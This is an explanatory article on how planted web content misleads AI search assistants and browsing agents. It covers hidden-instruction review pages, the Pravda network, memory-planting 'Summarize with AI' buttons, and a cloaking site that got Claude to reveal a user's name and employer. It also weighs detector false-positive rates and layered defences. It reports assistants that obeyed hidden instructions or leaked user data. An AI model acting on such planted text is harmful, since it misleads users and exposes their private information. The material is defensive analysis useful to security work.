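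Some voids last only hours or days, because false claims about a breaking story can spread before reporters have checked the facts. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, partly blamed such delays for chatbots' poor results in June 2025. Other voids are permanent because they concern something that never existed or happened. No newspaper reports that a village has no ferry, so someone who invents a ferry there may be the only source on it.

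### Fake reviews and an invented contest

The Guardian ran an early test of ChatGPT's search feature in December 2024. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Manipulated With Hidden Instructions*, the newspaper set up a fake review website, sent ChatGPT to it and asked about its contents. ChatGPT summarised an ordinary version of the page normally. A second version contained hidden text asking for a favourable review, and ChatGPT's answers about it were entirely positive, even when the visible reviews were negative.

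The hidden text in a third version of the page contained glowing fake reviews but no instructions, and ChatGPT's summary was again positive. A model that ignored every instruction on the page could still have relied on those reviews. However, the Guardian told ChatGPT which site to visit, so the test did not include the search step.

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, ran a test by publishing a made-up ranking on his personal website, which gets little traffic. He ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, based the ranking on a South Dakota contest that never took place, and put himself first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking to people who asked about it. Germain described the test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

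Germain had picked an almost perfect data void. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed practically no searches on the subject, so one page could easily dominate. The test is therefore weak evidence about topics that many people write about, and Germain expects AI to do well on common knowledge, where many sources agree.

But there can be nearly as little independent information online to answer commercial questions. Germain found AI answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study the product's maker had put online. He also cites research in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in about 44% of cases, relied on a blog post by a company that ranked itself first.

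Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a joke article saying she had won a later contest, but the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks his claim had more support by then from his own page, a few blog posts, and the BBC article in which he explained that the ranking was false. If he is right, his correction helped the false claim persist, because it repeated the same names and contest on a much more prominent site. This is a guess about two joke articles, but it suggests that debunking a claim may not be enough if the assistant treats every mention of it as support.

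### One assistant obeyed, eight repeated the claim

Search Engine World's test of twelve assistants in June 2026 allows a direct comparison between the two kinds of attack, because each page contained both a hidden instruction to praise the earbuds and a visible complaint that they stop holding a charge after about three months. The complaint had no evidence or named source. The testers had invented the brand, so the assistants could find no honest information about it anywhere.

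Nine of the twelve assistants fetched the page, and eight of those used it to answer. Of those eight, only Mistral followed the hidden instruction, but all repeated the complaint about the battery. Gemini, Mistral, Qwen and ERNIE presented it as fact, while Claude, Grok, Kimi and DeepSeek added that it was anecdotal or unverified. The ninth, Perplexity, told the user it couldn't retrieve the page, then suggested follow-up questions that mentioned the battery problem.

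A good answer should have mentioned the battery complaint, because the testers had asked what the page said and whether a buyer should know anything. But four of the eight wrongly presented the anonymous complaint as an established fault.

The hidden instruction may also have made the cautious half of the assistants more suspicious. Claude, Grok and Kimi noticed it and told the user, and it gave them an obvious reason to distrust the rest of the page. Only DeepSeek qualified the complaint without pointing out the instruction. More of the assistants might have accepted the false claim if the page had contained no instruction. Most assistants were run only once, so the test can't settle this, but anyone who wants to plant a falsehood has good reason to leave out the instruction.

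An assistant can also mislead a user without any planted text. Meta AI and Microsoft Copilot gave buying advice without opening the page, and Copilot recommended a real product with a similar name.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network of pro-Russian websites is the largest known collection of pages that may have been written for AI systems. Its sites only copy posts from Russian state media, official websites and Telegram channels, often by machine translation. In February 2024 Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network and linked it to TigerWeb, a company in occupied Crimea. The European Union imposed sanctions on the company in July 2025.

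Neither step stopped the Pravda network. In *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, Nelly P. (2026) reports that the research group CheckFirst had collected 15,046,455 articles from 88 sites in 47 languages by 28 October 2026. The network was adding about 18,000 articles a day.

The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, produced an older estimate of 3.6 million articles in 2024, which still circulates. It extrapolated the figure from a sample and thought it was probably too low. CheckFirst's newer data imply only about 3 million articles from June 2023 to the end of 2024. The two figures could be compatible, because CheckFirst removed possible duplicates and may have counted a different set of sites, but CheckFirst's figure is based on collected articles rather than extrapolation.

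Hardly anyone reads these articles. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The American Sunlight Project therefore suspected that the real audience was AI systems, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". It could work if AI companies train models on the articles, or if an AI search assistant retrieves them when a user asks a question. Researchers have since found around 40,000 of the network's English articles in Common Crawl, a widely used source of training data, but that does not show that any model learned a false claim from them.

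John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". NewsGuard treats this as a statement of the strategy. It may also be salesmanship, since Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A network's small audience is also weak evidence of this strategy, because copying articles automatically costs so little that the network could continue without a clear purpose.

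Wikipedia pages link to some of the sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. Nearly four in five were on the Russian (922) and Ukrainian (580) editions, while the English edition had 133. An editor who cites one of these sites may bring in state media material that Wikipedia's readers would otherwise distrust.

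A link is not a false claim, and DFRLab did not show that the network's operators had added any of the links. Some of the articles on Ukrainian Wikipedia document Russian military losses, which a pro-Kremlin campaign would be unlikely to work on. Most links led to a site with news about Crimea, so many editors probably needed a source for a local event and used the one they found. If so, the links are also a result of data voids, which led editors, like chatbots, to rely on a poor source.

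### How NewsGuard and its critics chose their questions

The best-known figure on the network comes from NewsGuard's March 2025 audit, in which ten chatbots repeated false claims spread by the network's sites in 33.55% of 450 answers. They debunked the claims in 48.22% of answers and did neither in 18.22%. Fifty-six answers linked to the network's articles. NewsGuard tested each chatbot on 15 claims and presented each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request meant to produce misinformation. Some of these requests included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards.

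The 33% rate is hard to apply to ordinary users because 150 of the 450 prompts were deliberate attempts to get misinformation. The rate comes to 151 answers, so the chatbots could have produced it by complying with all 150 of those prompts and repeating misinformation in response to only one of the other 300. The real split was surely less extreme, since McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard told DW, the German broadcaster, that neutral and leading questions had also drawn misinformation, although less often. But the overall rate doesn't show how much less often. NewsGuard also counted answers that repeated a claim with only a caveat urging caution, so the 151 include some that a careful reader might not have believed.

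Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test on 22 April 2025, using 13 prompts. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three were about broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, and five closely matched very specific stories on Pravda sites, with names and places so obscure that nobody had debunked the stories. They put each prompt to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 in four separate sessions from Manchester and four from Bern, which gave 416 answers.

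Only 21 of the answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Of those 34, 20 were responses to the obscure prompts and 14 to NewsGuard's. None of the 96 answers to the three prompts about widely debunked claims cited the network, and the chatbots used the good sources that existed on those claims instead.

Only four of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site used the links to support the claim. Two thirds of the rest warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to a known disinformation campaign. The other third treated the Pravda site as one side of a set of conflicting reports, which gives it more credit than it deserves. Just one answer identified a Pravda site itself as a source of disinformation.

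The researchers conclude that the chatbots were running into data voids and that there is little sign of successful grooming. Their numbers support the first conclusion better than the second. They acknowledge that deliberately filling data voids would produce the same pattern of citations, but argue that such a campaign would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas this network translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered it. That is a good argument about intent, but a network that publishes 18,000 articles a day will fill many voids without targeting them, and users will get the same answers as if it had filled them deliberately.

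In June 2025, NewsGuard blamed that month's failures on scarce and delayed information, an explanation closer to its critics' than its earlier one. Its later audits mostly cover false claims in the news generally, and their results vary widely. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims at a rate of 20%, and the rate for August was 35%. Chatbots are unlikely to have become that much worse in a month, so the choice of claims probably explains most of the difference. In January 2026, the rate was just over 28% across 11 chatbots and ten claims, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026).

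One change does look real. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that chatbots repeated 18% of false claims in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of prompts they gave no real answer to fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes this to web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events. Declining to answer about the ferry would have been safer for the walker, though less useful to most users. Of the answers that took a position in 2024, 26% were false, so roughly half of the rise from 18% to 35% came from chatbots no longer declining to answer.

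### Newer models on questions from data voids

The most relevant recent test is *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit that assesses news sites. It deliberately tests Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on data voids, in this case topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets had barely covered. The analysis covers 128 answers from each model about false or contested claims.

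Claude repeated the claim in 70% of the answers and Mistral in 71%. When Claude repeated the claim, it flagged or contradicted it in 60% of answers and presented it as true in 28%. Mistral flagged or contradicted it in 20% and presented it as true in 48%. Over all 128 answers, Claude therefore presented the claim as true about 20% of the time and Mistral about 34%.

One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it has not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found reports only in Russian state media, with no independent confirmation. This answer still counts as repeating the claim under GDI's scoring, although a model can do little more with such sources.

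Mistral got the same question eight times. Its answers ranged from saying that there was no evidence to stating flatly that Russia controlled the village. With that much variation, asking each assistant once, as Search Engine World mostly did, can easily put a product in the wrong group.

GDI also recorded what the models read. Claude opened more state-linked sites than Mistral but used fewer of them in its answers, so reading a bad source doesn't have to lead to a bad answer. GDI never saw Mistral read the main state outlets (TASS, RT and Sputnik), yet it still repeated as many claims. Mistral presumably found the claims on other sites that had copied or reported them.

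This may also explain why giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude made little difference to its answers in a GDI test. Across 34 matched pairs of answers, the sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and for one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim was similar (10 against 13). The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. NewsGuard had predicted the problem a year and a half earlier, reasoning that the Pravda sites only republish claims available elsewhere.

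InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) describes a larger study from July 2026, in which the British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by one Russian outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which is under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims. Another 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52% rebutted them.

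The headline rates from these four tests run from 5% to 71%, mostly because the researchers asked different questions and counted different things.

| Test | How the researchers chose the questions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims from the Pravda network, each put in three ways, one of them meant to produce misinformation | Repeating the claim as fact or with only a caveat | 34% of 450 answers |
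| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Five prompts from NewsGuard, three on widely debunked claims, five on obscure ones | Confirming the claim | 5% of 416 answers |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned Russian outlet | Supporting or amplifying the claim | About 17% of 3,000 answers |
| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, with or without a warning | 70% and 71% of 128 answers each |
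| GDI, same answers | The same topics | Presenting the claim as true | About 20% and 34% |

None of the researchers tested a sample of real users' questions. Alyukov and colleagues think that ordinary users will rarely see such claims, because the question has to be very specific, the topic poorly covered, and the chatbot's safeguards have to fail as well. This is plausible for claims about Ukrainian laboratories and villages, but less convincing for ferries, earbuds and accounting software, because people use search for specific questions on poorly covered topics like these.

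### Where search optimisation becomes spam

Most people who write pages with AI search in mind are not propagandists. Website owners were practising search engine optimisation, which means getting pages to rank higher, long before chatbots existed, and much of it is harmless. A real ferry company, for example, should put its timetable in plain text, use the words passengers search for and make sure crawlers can read the page. Search Engine Journal describes research on similar changes for AI search, such as simpler language, added statistics and quotations from good sources. These changes make an honest site more useful, but they can also make a dishonest site more convincing.

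Google's spam policies define spam as techniques used to deceive users or manipulate its search systems, and the definition now expressly includes attempts to manipulate AI responses in Google Search. PPC Land (2026) dates the new wording to 15 May 2026 and reports that Google was clarifying existing rules, not adding to them. Banned techniques include cloaking, paid links meant to raise a page's ranking, text hidden from visitors to influence search engines, and large numbers of pages that exist mainly to rank. Google allows text that appears when a visitor opens a menu or tab. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

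The Guardian's hidden reviews would clearly break Google's spam rules. Much of the Pravda network would too, if its purpose is to rank in search results, because Google's examples of spam include republishing and automatically translating other sites' content without adding value.

Germain's ranking is harder to classify. It was a single visible article on his own site, under his own name. The general definition covers it because he set out to manipulate AI responses, but software that looks for hidden text or mass production would have found neither. A company that ranks its own product first is even harder to classify, since it may sincerely think the product is the best. The same article could be ordinary advertising or spam depending on the writer's motive, which a search engine can't determine.

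Google's rules would cover the nonexistent ferry more clearly, because they also ban intentionally false information about a business or service. But to enforce that ban, Google would first have to find out that there is no ferry, and the data void makes this as hard for Google as for the assistant.

Demotion also works less well in a data void. A page that drops 20 places on a popular search will hardly be seen, but if only three pages mention the subject, the assistant may well read all of them. Google's rules apply only to Google Search, so an assistant that uses another index may still find a page that Google has removed.

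### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Some companies have found a way to influence recommendations without relying on page text or ranking. Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?*, from February 2026, describes buttons that open the visitor's own AI assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary of the page, as the visitor expects, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend in later conversations.

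Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by email. The requests came from 31 real businesses, one of which sold security products, in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Ready-made tools for building the buttons are freely available and marketed as a form of search optimisation.

Clicking the button puts the request into the visitor's own message, so the software labels it as coming from the user and the assistant has good reason to comply. If the assistant saves the request in its memory, the company could benefit weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button and asks for a recommendation.

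Microsoft counted attempts but not how many succeeded. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour people had reported in its own Copilot no longer occurred. Unlike someone misled by a planted page, a user can check for this kind of influence directly, because most assistants with a memory let people read its entries and delete any they don't recognise.

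## Why public sources are hard to filter

A company that runs browsing agents could check every page before the model reads it and discard those that contain attacks. Developers have built many detectors for this, which label text as an attack or as harmless. Most of the planted instructions that researchers have found on the web are crude and repetitive, so a detector should be able to recognise them. It is harder to avoid flagging harmless pages by mistake.

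### Harmless pages that look like attacks

When Google searched the web for injection phrases, most of the matches were harmless, such as a GitHub repository of teaching material. Similarly, the phrases Khodayari and colleagues used matched 20,350 pages, but only 9,676 of those contained an instruction for an AI system. A user who asks an assistant to explain prompt injection will send it to pages like the other 10,674, which matched the phrases but contained no such instruction.

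Filters produce even more false alarms on the pages that deployed agents read. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with about 1.09 million pages that a browsing agent had read over the previous year and that a classifier or a list of 25 text patterns had marked as suspicious. Three language models judged every page twice, and the researchers kept a page if at least four of the six votes called it an attack. They kept only 5.3% of the pages. The classifier had marked about 603,000 pages, so even if it had found every real attack, only about one in ten of its flags would have been right.

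Ordinary pages also contain features that attackers use, such as comments in the source and hidden form fields. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) added harmless features of this kind to its test pages. Average accuracy across more than 20 models was about 90% on pages with none of them and 81% on pages with three. Adding more made little difference. Only 44 pages had none, so the 90% is a rough figure.

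README files are even harder to filter because they often contain legitimate instructions. *PIShield* (2025), which presents a prompt injection detector, acknowledges that such instructions can trigger the detector and that the distinction between them and an attack is often unclear.

The most promising approach is to train detectors on matched pairs of pages. Chen and colleagues built 38,675 pairs of pages that differ only in whether they contain an injection. They trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, to give the attacked page the higher score. Because both pages have the same topic and layout, the detector can't rely on either to identify attacks. On HTML pages, it wrongly flagged 1.4% of clean pages, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from a written prompt, flagged 14.3%. Better training doesn't help with a line that is an attack for one user and a legitimate request for another,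 since the page is the same in both cases.

### Eight bad pages in a million

Khodayari and colleagues' scan found planted instructions on about eight pages in a million. At that rate, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean pages would flag about eight bad pages and 1,000 clean ones in a million random pages, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

The general formula is

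S = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

where S is the share of flags that are right, p is the share of pages with an attack, c is the share of attacks the detector catches, and f is the share of clean pages it wrongly flags. When attacks are this rare, raising c from 99% to 100% changes almost nothing. For half of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean page in 126,000.

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) call this the base-rate problem in *PromptShield* and conclude that a usable detector needs an extremely low false-positive rate. A detector's false-positive rate depends heavily on which pages it checks, as the table shows for one detector.

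| Pages checked | Bad pages per million | Bad pages flagged | Clean pages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random web pages | 8 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Riskier pages, if one in 1,000 is bad | 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| Suspicious pages from Chen and colleagues' agent | 53,000 | 52,500 | 950 | 98% |
| Pages that match Khodayari and colleagues' phrases | 475,000 | 471,000 | 525 | 99.9% |

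Running the detector only on pages that a quick search marks as suspicious would help less than the last two rows suggest, because the clean pages in that group are harmless pages that resemble injections, and the detector would do worse on them. If it wrongly flagged 15% of them instead of 0.1%, the share of its flags that were correct on the agent's suspicious pages would drop from 98% to 27%.

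Pattern matching also misses any attack that doesn't use familiar wording. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports tests of a detector on three benchmarks, and the results suggest that pattern matching catches at most 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections.

When an agent browses riskier pages, a larger share of flags are correct, but only because the agent encounters more attacks. The rate of one bad page in 1,000 is a guess, but an agent that reads job advertisements or unfamiliar shops' websites will presumably encounter more than eight bad pages per million.

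False positives add up over a long task. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of clean pages, an agent that reads 20 clean pages has a 2% chance of at least one false flag. At BrowseSafe-Guard's rate for HTML the chance is 24%, and at GPT-6 Astra's it is 95%. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the benchmark's clean pages are typical, though ordinary pages may well be easier to classify.

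A false flag doesn't have to end the task, however. Zhang and colleagues replace a flagged page with a notice explaining what happened, so the agent can look elsewhere. A mistake then does less harm when many pages have the same information, but if the flagged page is the only one with the footpath's bus times, the walker still doesn't get them. Zhang and colleagues also suggest sending borderline cases to a slower, more capable model.

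### What current detectors catch

No detector in these studies matches the one in the example, which catches 99% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Chen and colleagues compared BrowseSafe-Guard with 16 other models on 18,350 pages, half of which contained an injection. The table shows some of their results for HTML. The share of attacks caught is calculated from the accuracy and false-positive rates they report.

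| Detector | Attacks caught | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 11% | 1.4% |

General-purpose models either flag many clean pages or miss many attacks. Claude Fable 5.1 also refused to answer on at least a quarter of the pages. It wrongly flagged 6.5% of the clean HTML pages it answered on, or 23.6% if refusals count as flags.

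BrowseSafe-Guard looks much better and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading general models. But its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages, while the other models received only a prompt. Its false-positive rate also rose to 7.4% when the pages were in Markdown instead of HTML.

Developers can lower a detector's false-positive rate by making it flag only the text it scores as most suspicious, but then it misses more attacks. Jacob and colleagues measured this for their detector, PromptShield. It caught 94.8% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, 65.3% at 0.1%, and 47.5% at 0.05%. These results somewhat overstate the detector's performance, because the researchers set the cut-off scores using the test data, which they say they should not have done. The test also used chatbot requests and short documents, not web pages.

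Detectors can perform much worse on unfamiliar data. Meta reported that its PromptGuard detector caught 71% of attacks at a false-positive rate of about 1%, but it caught 12.8% of attacks on Jacob and colleagues' benchmark.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text, then measured how often a classifier scored a random attack higher than a random harmless text. One classifier did so 99.6% of the time on new examples from the datasets it was trained on. On datasets left out of its training, the figure fell to 91.2%, which means it ranked the pair wrongly about 20 times as often. A classifier can learn, for example, that anything formatted like an office email is harmless, but that rule helps only when the test data come from the same dataset.

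Fomin also tested several ready-made detectors. PromptGuard 2, the newer version of Meta's detector, flagged only 0.4% of harmless text but caught just 37% of indirect injections. A detector from Deepset caught nearly every attack but also flagged 82% of harmless text.

The BrowseSafe detector has more trouble with attacks in unfamiliar parts of a page than with unfamiliar websites. The original version caught 84% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues then retrained it with some kinds of data left out and compared F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct (1 is perfect). The score was 0.905 in the ordinary test, 0.935 on websites missing from the training data, 0.863 on new types of attack and 0.788 on attacks in unfamiliar parts of the page.

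New types of attack appear over time. The first BrowseSafe benchmark, from November 2025, covered 11 types, and its successor covers 24. Some of the additions, such as fake policy updates, were common on real websites. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) compared public collections of attacks and found that widely used benchmarks for agents test only some of the ways to build an attack. Contestants in a competition that let them revise their attacks favoured methods that those benchmarks underrepresent. Attackers who adapt their text to a particular defence have beaten many published detectors.

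### Trusting a whole site

A company could skip most of this checking by deciding which sites to trust. This looks easy in the scan by Khodayari and colleagues, which found instructions on only 285 of 24.8 million sites. Blocking those 285 would have removed all the known cases and barely affected users.

However, outsiders wrote the text on 106 of the 285 sites. Commenters and other users wrote it on 81, and people such as employers posting jobs on 25. Blocking a job board because some advertisements contain text aimed at AI systems would also remove every honest advertisement. The list would also miss new sites and any whose instructions didn't match the search phrases.

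Allowing only reputable sites doesn't keep out attackers who can post on those sites. Zhang and colleagues assume one kind of attacker who controls a website and another who can only post on a legitimate site. A list of trusted sites stops the first kind, unless the attacker has broken into a trusted site, but not the second. If the list includes Wikipedia, the agent accepts text from almost anyone who edits an article, and if it includes GitHub, the agent accepts any README a stranger uploads.

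Blocking public sources makes AI systems less useful. A coding agent without GitHub can't read the instructions for much of the software it needs to install, and an assistant without Wikipedia loses a good source on many subjects. A short list of approved sites can suit a specialised product, but a general assistant's developers can't predict which sites it will need.

An assistant could instead judge each text separately, preferring Wikipedia revisions that have stood for a day or repositories whose owners have a long record. Such rules would stop the simplest attacks and still let the assistant use both sites. But attackers on GitHub have already faked stars and development histories, and a false claim in an obscure Wikipedia article can easily last more than a day.

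### Text that visitors cannot see

A filter that deletes hidden text before it reaches the model would remove most of the instructions that researchers have found on web pages, without having to detect which text is an attack. Khodayari and colleagues found about 70% of the instructions in places a browser never displays, such as comments and headers, and styling hid many of the rest.

Hidden text is hard to filter because legitimate sites use it too. Some of it is for blind visitors, whose software reads it aloud, and an agent may need a hidden form field to submit a booking. If a filter deletes all hidden content, the agent will fail at some ordinary tasks.

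Deciding which text is visible also takes work. Khodayari and colleagues loaded each page in a browser, waited 30 seconds for it to finish, and examined how the text appeared. An assistant that answers in a few seconds can't wait that long. One of their tests for hidden text was low contrast with the background, which would also flag the pale grey small print on many legitimate pages. A simpler rule could delete only comments and headers, which an agent rarely needs, but it would miss text hidden by styling.

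Removing all hidden text from a page would still leave visible instructions, which are the hardest to detect. Zhang and colleagues tested more than 20 models and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of clean pages passed. Guessing would score 50%. The models averaged between 87% and 92% on attacks in the hidden parts of a page, but about 75% on attacks worked into an ordinary paragraph.

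### Pages that change after the check

A company can scan a page when it indexes the site, but the agent may receive different text later because the owner has edited the page or uses cloaking, which shows different content to different visitors. Willison (2026) described a case in July in which the researcher Ayush Paul built a website that showed its attack only to visitors identifying themselves as Claude's fetcher. A scanner that identified itself differently would have missed the attack, as would a person using a browser.

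Paul's site got Claude to reveal the user's name, home city and employer. The attack relied on Claude following links on pages it had already fetched. Anthropic has since stopped its fetch tool from following those links.

Cloaking and late edits fail against a detector that reads exactly what the agent is about to read. Zhang and colleagues designed theirs to check the raw text returned by the browser, because a model summarizing the page might follow the injected instruction or leave it out of the summary. This means the company has to check every page on every visit. The BrowseSafe detector takes less than a second per page and runs while the agent plans its next step, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 23 seconds or more at the same job.

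A company can avoid the repeated checks by scanning a page once, saving that copy and giving the agent only the saved version. This works well for an encyclopedia article or an old README, but badly for ticket prices or any page that requires a login.

### False claims contain no instruction

Detectors look for instructions. Chen and colleagues kept a malicious page in their benchmark only if it contained an instruction that tried to redirect an agent from its task. A page that only gave false information, such as a listing for an evening ferry that doesn't exist, wouldn't qualify. If such a page appeared among the clean pages, flagging it would count as a false positive.

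A filter for false claims would have to check facts, for example by comparing the page with other sources and flagging anything that none of them supports. This works for well-covered subjects, where an assistant would probably find the contradiction anyway. In a data void, where little has been published on a subject, the filter can't distinguish an invented ferry service from a real one that started last week, because only one page mentions either. Filtering out every claim with a single source would remove much of what people search for, such as a small shop's opening hours.

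Filtering by publisher doesn't solve this either, because other sites may repeat the claim. This presumably happened in the Global Disinformation Index's test with a list of excluded sites. An assistant can still warn the user that it found a claim in only one place, without removing the page.

### Is a 99% filter worth having?

Willison, who named prompt injection, thinks imperfect filters are the wrong approach. Willison (2025) wrote that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the 1% that gets through. In *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, he called such a filter "effectively worthless". He was responding to researchers at Google DeepMind, who expect no single defence to solve the problem and propose combining automated attack testing, monitoring, filters and ordinary security engineering.

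His argument is strongest when the attacker is persistent. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) similarly argues that even a very small failure rate is unacceptable for agents with access to email, banking or company software.

Supporters of filters can cite Anthropic's test of its browser agent against an automated attacker that adapted its text and had 100 attempts in each test environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, new safeguards around the model cut the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%.

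In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) combined a check on the user's message, rules that rank retrieved text below the developer's instructions, and a check on the answer. The three layers together reduced the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, while the best single layer reduced it to 38.6%. The false-positive rate was 4.8%. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o, so there were presumably more successful attacks to prevent.

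Chen and colleagues' results give another reason to have a separate check. They asked 15 models to carry out tasks on pages with injections, and separately to say whether each page contained an attack. In 74% of cases where a model followed an injection, it identified the attack on that page in the other test. Checking pages first could therefore have stopped about three quarters of those attacks using the same models, although most of these models also flag many clean pages.

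Willison now has more confidence in the models themselves. In June 2026, he wrote about a challenge in which some 2,000 people sent an AI assistant about 6,000 emails to try to make it reveal a secret. None succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6. Willison thinks this suggests that training has made attacks much harder, but he still wouldn't rely on that training where an attack could do irreversible damage. His caution is justified because, even if every email had been an equally good attempt, 6,000 failures would be consistent with a success rate of up to about one in 2,000.

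Much of the disagreement arises because people picture different attackers. Someone who added a joke to a web page years ago won't revise it, so a filter that recognises the joke will stop it every time. But models already ignore most instructions of this kind. In Khodayari and colleagues' experiment, even small models reading plain text followed only 8% of the instructions. At that rate, a model that read a million random pages would obey fewer than one of the eight instructions it encountered. The filter in the worked example would then wrongly flag more than 1,500 clean pages for each instruction it kept the model from obeying, and many of those instructions are only requests for nonsense.

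A filter is more useful for an agent that often reads text from strangers, such as a coding agent that labels new GitHub issues, because attacks are more common in that text and a person can review what the filter flags. But even if the filter stops 99 attacks, the damage from the hundredth still depends on what the agent has permission to do.

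## Defences that limit what a bad page can do

An agent that reads enough of the web will eventually open a page whose planted text got past every filter. Suppose a walker gives a browsing agent access to their mailbox and asks it to check the footpath page for the time of the last bus and email it to a friend, Sam. The page's owner has replaced the request about otters with one for the reader's private emails. Once the agent reads that request, the outcome depends on whether the model follows it and, if so, what the agent can do.

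### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Developers train the model on ordinary tasks that involve reading web pages, emails and files containing planted instructions. They reward it for finishing each task without following those instructions. This adds no extra step while the agent is running, and every product that uses the model benefits.

The training has to keep up with attackers, so OpenAI uses an automated system to search for new attacks on its browsing agent, then trains the agent on those attacks. The news site TechInformed describes one in which the system left an email in a test inbox with an instruction to send a resignation note. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and followed the instruction. After an update, OpenAI's defences flagged the attempt.

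The best comparison between companies comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in which people try to hijack AI agents. It worked with the British and American governments' AI institutes and several developers to turn attacks from these contests into a benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1, gives results for 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Claude Opus 5 and 6.5% against Claude Fable 5. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%.

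The Claude models had no safeguards specific to prompt injection in this test, so training probably explains much of their lead. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because other companies' models may have had extra safeguards, and a separate classifier passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The rate also depends heavily on the set of attacks. On an earlier edition of the benchmark, Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On the later edition, which has nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, its rate more than doubled.

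Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Training can also go too far, because a coding agent still has to follow the legitimate steps in a README.

### Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

An agent can be safe from some attacks even if its model falls for them. In 2023, Willison proposed using two models, one that plans and acts and another that reads untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues developed this idea in 2025 into a design called CaMeL, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains in detail. For the walker's request, it would work roughly like this:

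1. A planning model receives the walker's request but not the web page. It writes a short program that fetches the page, extracts the time of the last bus, looks up Sam's address and sends the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. Only the interpreter can use the tools.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the page and returns the bus time. It has no tools and can't give the planning model instructions.
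4. The interpreter stores the bus time with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it.
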